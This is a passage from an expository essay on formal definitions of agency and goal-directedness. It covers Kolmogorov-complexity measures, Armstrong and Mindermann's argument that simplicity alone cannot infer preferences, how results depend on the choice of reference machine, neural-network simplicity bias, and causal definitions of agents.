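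Kosoy has therefore also defined a version in which a program's complexity depends on its resources as well as its length. This version counts the time and memory needed to prepare the program and to run it. She takes the logarithm of the times, so a search through 2^n combinations adds about as much as n bits of program length. If the puzzle solver has to search 2^250 combinations, its complexity is about 650 bits instead of 400. The score can now grow with the difficulty of the problem, which better matches what Dennett had in mind.

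In this version, Kosoy adds a penalty for the agent's beliefs, which grows as they depart from the universal prior. Without it, beliefs like the dogmatic prior could make any policy optimal. She later noticed that the definition also makes sense without penalties for time, because an agent may use the universal prior as its beliefs, and no program can compute the best policy for that prior. Such a policy has an infinite score on every machine. For other policies, changing the machine changes the score by at most a constant. This improves on Legg and Hutter's measure, although the constant may still exceed the score of a simple system.

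### Armstrong and Mindermann's objection

An AI that serves someone has to work out what that person wants, but people often act against their own wishes. The AI therefore knows neither the person's reward function nor how they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the person's way of pursuing a reward function a planner, which is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π.

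Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple hypotheses, the usual remedy for this kind of ambiguity, does not work here.

Take a chess player who plays sensibly but keeps losing her queen to the same trap. Here are five pairs that give all her moves:

| Reward | Planner |
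|---|---|
| R: winning | p: looks a few moves ahead and overlooks the trap |
| −R: losing | −p: does whatever p would do with the opposite reward |
| one point for each move that she in fact makes | takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| minus one point for each move that she in fact makes | takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |
| always zero | makes her moves whatever the reward |

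Only the pair in the top row is a reasonable account of her. The pair below it fits her behaviour because the two minus signs cancel. In the bottom three pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, the reward or the planner encodes the whole policy.

The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. To prove this, suppose the shortest program for her policy has a million bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair yields the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, say 50 bits. Every compatible pair must therefore have a complexity of at least 999,950 bits, because a simpler pair would give a shorter program for the policy. A short instruction also turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, "Give one point for the move that the policy makes, and take the best move" might need another 50 bits, so this pair has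 a complexity of at most 1,000,050 bits, which is within 100 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

A similar argument covers the pair (−p, −R). A short program negates both a planner and a reward, and running it again restores them, so the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most the program's length. We should expect hardly any difference in a language where "take the largest" and "take the smallest" are equally short.

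These bounds hold only up to the length of the basic instructions, so they depend on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one can design a language in which the reasonable pair has the one-bit program "0" and all other pairs have very long programs. They call a language c-reasonable if none of the operations involved, such as adding the minus signs or turning a policy into a reward, raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. They leave it to intuition how small c must be and, citing Müller's work, call the choice of a reasonable language an open problem. The dependence matters less here than it did for 18-bit strings, because a language could favour the reasonable pair by thousands of bits only if that pair, or something close to it, were built into the language.

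### Why more data does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Every pair in the table gives the same actions in every situation, so each new observation multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs by the same factor, and their relative odds stay the same as in the prior. More data therefore never outweigh a bad choice of machine, as they eventually do in forecasting.

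Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferring rewards from behaviour. Behaviour does not reveal whether a constant has been added to every reward, but this is harmless because the same policies remain optimal. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguities. But observing an agent of unknown rationality in new environments does not separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel in every environment.

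Davidson's comparison with thermometers would fit these pairs better than it fitted Ella's interpreters, because the pairs always give the same prediction of the player's next move. But an assistant that took over her game would try to win if it maximized R and to lose if it maximized −R. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if an assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss, compared with the best policy, is at least half of the largest possible loss.

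The argument so far shows that simplicity can't favour the reasonable pair by more than a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that simplicity counts heavily against this pair, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how much of her behaviour comes from such biases and how much from preferences. Judgments about this vary between cultures, between people who disagree about what is rational, and even within one person, depending on the order of the questions. If an account of her depends on such accidents, the policy alone can't determine it, so specifying it takes extra bits.

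Armstrong and Mindermann say that this part of the argument is qualitative. If a brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for its policy may contain them too, and the reasonable pair would then need few extra bits. It would still be only about as simple as the degenerate pairs, so the practical conclusion is the same.

### Replies and added assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. Many methods already make such an assumption by treating people as rational apart from random noise, so that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes −R, but it also makes a person who makes the same mistake every time seem to want its result. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong and simplicity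 alone too weak, and they hope for something in between. They mention a promising attempt in which a flexible model of the planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a demonstrator with systematic biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider the more ambitious idea of treating biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. This would supply a prior over planners. But it seems extremely hard to do in practice, and it assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they deny. People can judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share some normative assumptions not learned from observation.

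In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that she argues the opposite, namely that one can ascribe a utility function on the basis of behaviour alone. Her measure does separate the rewards in the table. Take the puzzle solver again, with charges for computing time, and suppose that the cheapest program that solves as many puzzles costs 600 bits and that the solver's own policy costs 1,000:

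| Utility function | Bits to state it | g | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| solve the puzzles | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| leave the puzzles unsolved | 305 | 0 | −305 |
| make exactly these moves | 1,010 | 1,000 | −10 |
| always zero | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Nearly every random program leaves the puzzles unsolved at least as well as the solver does, so the measure does not count that goal as an explanation of the solver's behaviour. It can reject −R because it depends only on how well a policy serves a utility function, not on which planner connects them. Using it amounts to assuming that agents tend to succeed at what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann would count as a normative assumption about the planner. Their theorem concerns simplicity alone, so Kosoy's definition does not contradict it.

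The assumption is reasonable for a puzzle solver but less so for people. Suppose a man smokes every day and wishes he could stop. His smoking serves the goal of smoking far better than most random policies would, and does nothing for the goal of stopping. If he also buys nicotine patches and avoids friends who smoke, a utility function that includes stopping may score somewhat better, but only to the extent that these efforts succeed. Economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann object that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that one wanted to fail.

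A reader of *PreDCA* raised a different problem by comparing two utility functions that disagree about whether it would be good to put all human brains in vats and make them feel happy. An average person's behaviour scores about equally well under both, because nobody is in a position to do this. If the function that approves of the vats is simpler, it gets the higher probability. Another reader asked how an AI could use K(U), which no program can calculate, and the reply was that it would make increasingly well-informed guesses. Better guesses would not solve the vat problem, because the formula itself would give the wrong goal the higher probability.

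Kosoy conjectured, roughly, that a sufficiently intelligent policy determines its utility function well enough for an assistant to act on that function. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the utility function somewhere far from anything the policy does, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated. If the utility is set to zero after some action that the policy never takes, the policy remains optimal, but the change matters once an assistant can take that action on the person's behalf.

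## Ways to make such definitions depend less on the machine

The choice of language can determine whether a system counts as an agent. Suppose we call a system an agent if describing it by its goal takes fewer bits than describing it by a table of its response to each situation, and a device otherwise. If the goal takes 30 bits in language A and 220 in language B, and the table takes 45 bits in both, the system is an agent in A and a device in B.

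Suppose each new situation adds one bit to the table and none to the description of the goal. After 175 new situations the two descriptions are equally long in B, and after that the goal's is shorter there too. In a language where the goal takes a million bits to describe, this would take about a million situations, but it would happen eventually in every language. A thermostat's table has only a few entries and never grows, so its status depends on the language however long we watch it.

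The choice of universal machine also does not affect whether an infinite sequence is random. A sequence is nonrandom if the number of bits saved by compressing its initial segments has no upper bound. Changing the machine changes each compressed length by at most a constant, so it does not affect whether the savings are bounded. *Realism about the external world* (2026) applies the same rule to a theory built on universal priors, and counts as the theory's predictions only what holds for every universal machine. For example, as a run of 1s gets longer, the probability that the next bit is also 1 approaches certainty on every machine, though how quickly depends on the machine.

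### Growing gaps and large margins

We could therefore call a system an agent if the saving from describing it by its goal grows without limit. The result depends on which other descriptions we compare with the goal. If we allow only tables, a lamp that is always on counts as an agent, because its table keeps growing while the goal "stay on" remains short. If we allow all programs, nothing is an agent, because a planning program of fixed length can turn any goal into a program for the system's behavior, which limits the saving to a fixed amount. A compromise would allow only programs that answer within a time limit, such as some fixed power of the length of the question. Ordinary machines can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so the same programs would qualify on all of them.

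Real systems raise a further problem, since each of them is itself a device of limited length. Take a chess program whose code has 10 million bits, and suppose that stating its goal takes 1,000 bits. A table of its moves takes 5 bits per position. It often misses the best move, so predicting its moves from the goal still takes 2 bits per position to record the exceptions. (These numbers are invented too.)

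| Positions seen | Table | Goal and exceptions | The program's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 2,001,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 20,001,000 | 10,000,000 |

The goal gives the shortest description for a long time, but its list of exceptions keeps growing while the code stays the same length. The device description therefore eventually becomes shorter in every language, as it would for any system of fixed length that keeps making mistakes. If the program never made mistakes, the goal would remain the shorter description, but never by more than the length of the code.

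For real systems we therefore have to settle for a large margin over a stated number of situations. After a million positions, the goal is ahead by about 3 million bits, so an interpreter of 5,200 or even 100,000 bits would not change the result. A language designed to give this goal a long description still could, so we also need to restrict the allowed languages, for example with Hutter's short-compiler criterion. A system with a margin of only 20 or 30 bits would not be classified either way. That seems right for a thermostat, but it also excludes most of the paths that Orseau and colleagues classified.

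Neither version helps identify what an agent wants, because a reward and its opposite can fit the same behaviour equally well no matter how long we watch.

### A language fixed by physics

In thermodynamics the translation constant matters very little. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use Gács's definition of entropy, which applies to a single physical state. They divide the possible states into small cells, and the entropy of a cell is its Kolmogorov complexity plus the logarithm of its volume. Unlike the usual definitions, this one requires a universal machine but no probabilities for the states.

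One bit of entropy is about 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine two languages whose interpreters for each other take 12 gibibytes, or about 10^11 bits, far more than any practical interpreter they know of. The entropy of any system would still differ by at most 10^-12 joules per kelvin between the two languages. By comparison, warming a gram of water by one degree at room temperature adds about 0.014 joules per kelvin, or 1.5 × 10^21 bits.

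Machine dependence is negligible here because the quantities are very large. It would matter in the example of languages A and B, where the two descriptions differ by at most 175 bits.

Ebtekar and Hutter also suggest that physics might restrict the machines. They picture a computer as a microscopic control head that moves along infinite tapes, as in a Turing machine. Such a head has no room for much built-in data, so the laws of nature may determine which strings are simple. They hope to make this argument rigorous in future work.

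A limit on the size of the head would limit the translation constants. For example, 45 bits are enough to specify any Turing machine with five states and two symbols, so a universal machine can imitate each of them with those 45 bits and a fixed interpreter. Such a limit would rule out Müller's machine with a million random bits inside. But a head with 30 states can hold about 400 bits of instructions and is still microscopic. That may be enough to build in a dogmatic prior for a simple policy, and it is more than the 190 bits by which A and B differ on the goal. Physics could therefore exclude the most extreme machines but still leave differences of a few hundred bits.

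### A language fixed by the observer or the learner

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a fixed reference machine access to all the data an observer already has, and calls the result her information vantage point. Her forecasts then do almost as well as those of any expert she could consult in practice. According to the paper, she need not worry about having the wrong machine, because her data would already encode a more suitable one.

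Suppose an observer works in language B but has an interpreter for A among her data. She can then point to the interpreter in a few bits. If the pointer takes 10 bits, her description of the goal takes 40 bits in total, which is shorter than the 45-bit table. An observer who doesn't know A would still call the system a device. The verdict is still relative, but it depends on what the observer knows, which is less arbitrary than a free choice of language.

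Trained neural networks offer a reference that we can measure. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied networks that take seven bits as input and answer 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so we can write each function as a string of 128 answers, which gives 2^128 functions. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and counted how often each function appeared. The probability of a function f fell roughly as 2^-K(f), where K here is a Lempel–Ziv complexity, a computable measure based on how many new patterns appear as one reads the string.

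The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. This growth offsets the lower probability of each complex function, so the network produces every level of complexity about equally often. When Mingard and colleagues drew the weights from a distribution eight times as wide, the preference for simple functions weakened. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the network now mostly produced complex ones.

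The difference also showed up after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test. The network with the stronger preference for simplicity made far fewer errors when the function to be learned was simple, and both did badly on very complex functions. Experiments on two standard image sets gave similar results, although they used a different measure of complexity.

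We could use such a network as a language by taking −log₂ P(f) as the description length of f. Every predictor, including a bad one, defines description lengths in this way (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*), so the informative finding is that these networks' lengths resemble a standard compression measure and suit the data people train them on. We can't determine from the experiment which universal machine the networks agree with, because even between two of the most compact languages, the known interpreter is about 130 bits long, which is longer than the 128-bit strings.

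The bias towards simplicity also varies between kinds of network. Work cited in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) found that its strength depends on the activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each unit. The same work found a stronger bias in transformers, the networks behind current language models, than in LSTMs, an older design. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites networks with specially designed activation functions that favour complexity instead, and data sets on which transformers fail because their bias towards simplicity is so strong.

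Some functions that are easy to program are hard for a transformer to learn. The parity of a row of bits, which is 1 if the row has an odd number of 1s, takes one line of code. But flipping any bit changes the answer, and transformers have difficulty learning functions that are so sensitive to their input. Parity would therefore count as complex under a reference language based on transformers.

A theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) seems at first to close this gap. For transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision, a measure of the total size of the weights, minimized over all such networks that compute f, is asymptotically K(f)/log₂ K(f). Each weight holds only a few bits, but if N weights are nonzero, the position of each one among the possible connections carries about log₂ N more. So N nonzero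 weights can encode about N log₂ N bits, and a function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 of them.

The theorem shows only that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1, so the difference between them may keep growing. Musat's translation from networks to programs, for example, allows an error proportional to N. The invariance theorem already bounds the difference in complexity between any two universal machines by a constant, so the first theorem can't help us choose among them. The first theorem also concerns the smallest possible network, which training may not find.

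A learner's bias is a reasonable reference for questions about that learner, but not for unrelated questions such as whether a worm is an agent. If two goals fit a network's training equally well, for example, the network's bias is relevant evidence about which one it acquired.

### Definitions that do without simplicity

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent causally, roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the opposite side otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and choosing left gets it 30 percent of the time.

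If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and lets the mouse learn this, the mouse starts going left. It also switches sides if the ice makes it slip three times in four. To find out what the mouse wants, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

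Kenton and colleagues make two objections to definitions based on compression. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour can't be compressed, because it is already as short as any description. Compression also depends only on what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly might count as an agent that wants to stop the water, even though it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

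This definition does not use a programming language, so whether the thermostat counts as an agent no longer depends on the choice of language. It depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a game-playing program as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

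The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also doesn't use a programming language. It predicts a system's decisions from a utility function by taking the most random policy that achieves each level of success, so the predictions assume only the goal and some degree of competence. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than random guessing. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 1 − H(0.8), or about 0.28 bits, where H is the entropy function from the coin examples. A mouse that always goes toward it scores 1 bit. In a small grid world with a cliff, a policy's score fell toward zero as the experimenters made more of its moves random.

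The score does not change if we multiply the utilities by a constant, and it is zero for anything the system can't influence. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it, because the measure gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success. The paper notes that one could give such failures a negative score.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the utility function may refer to the system's own actions. Sensible choices can also give different scores. Suppose we also record which of 1,024 spots on the cheese the mouse bites, and it always bites the same one. If we allow goals about the spot, its score rises from 1 bit to 11. Nothing like the invariance theorem limits such changes. The paper mentions that we could penalize complicated utility functions instead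 of restricting the variables, but then we would again need a language in which to measure their complexity.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every definition of agency has this problem. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt to its inputs, and they say someone has to choose a standard for each. For the boundary, Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For goals, a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill unless some further principle excludes such goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise argues that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or internal mechanisms.

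Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong for some of them. Whether we ask about the thermostat or about the thermostat and its designers is part of the question, much as randomness is relative to a fair coin or some other source. Two people who fix the boundary and the variables can run the same experiment and agree on the result. If they measure simplicity, they must also agree on a language, which the question doesn't specify.

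### Is there an equivalence theorem for agency?

No published theorem seems to show that two independently motivated definitions of agency classify the same systems as agents. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) presents several definitions as alternatives, including Kosoy's definition, Wentworth's definition of coherence (a policy must not contradict itself), and the idea that an agent contains a "goal-slot" for which it optimizes.

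Some existing results connect two versions of the same idea. Wentworth's identity between utility and description length holds because he constructs the code from the utility function. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their experiments recover the correct diagram of who decides what and for which goal. But the theorem assumes that the system already contains agents with utility functions, and it leaves open whether another definition would pick out the same agents.

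The definitions in fact disagree about familiar systems:

| System | Is the goal the shorter description? | Does it adapt to new consequences? | Does a utility function predict it well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained go network, no longer learning | yes | no, unless we include its training | yes |
| thermostat | depends on the language | no, unless we include its designers | yes, for room temperature |
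| mouse that learns where the cheese is | depends on the language | yes | yes |

An equivalence would therefore need extra conditions. One could require a high score from the utility function in many different worlds, but the current score would not be enough, because consistent failure counts as much as success. A mouse that always turns right scores the full bit whether the cheese is on the right or the left, yet it never adapts. If failure counted as negative, the mouse could get a full score in both worlds only by adapting and turning toward the cheese.

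The converse fails even then. A mouse that chases the cheese on dry ground and runs away from it on ice adapts to changes in both, but no utility function that depends only on getting the cheese predicts its behavior in both conditions. The theorem of Kenton and colleagues excludes this mouse by assuming that every agent maximizes its expected utility in every situation.
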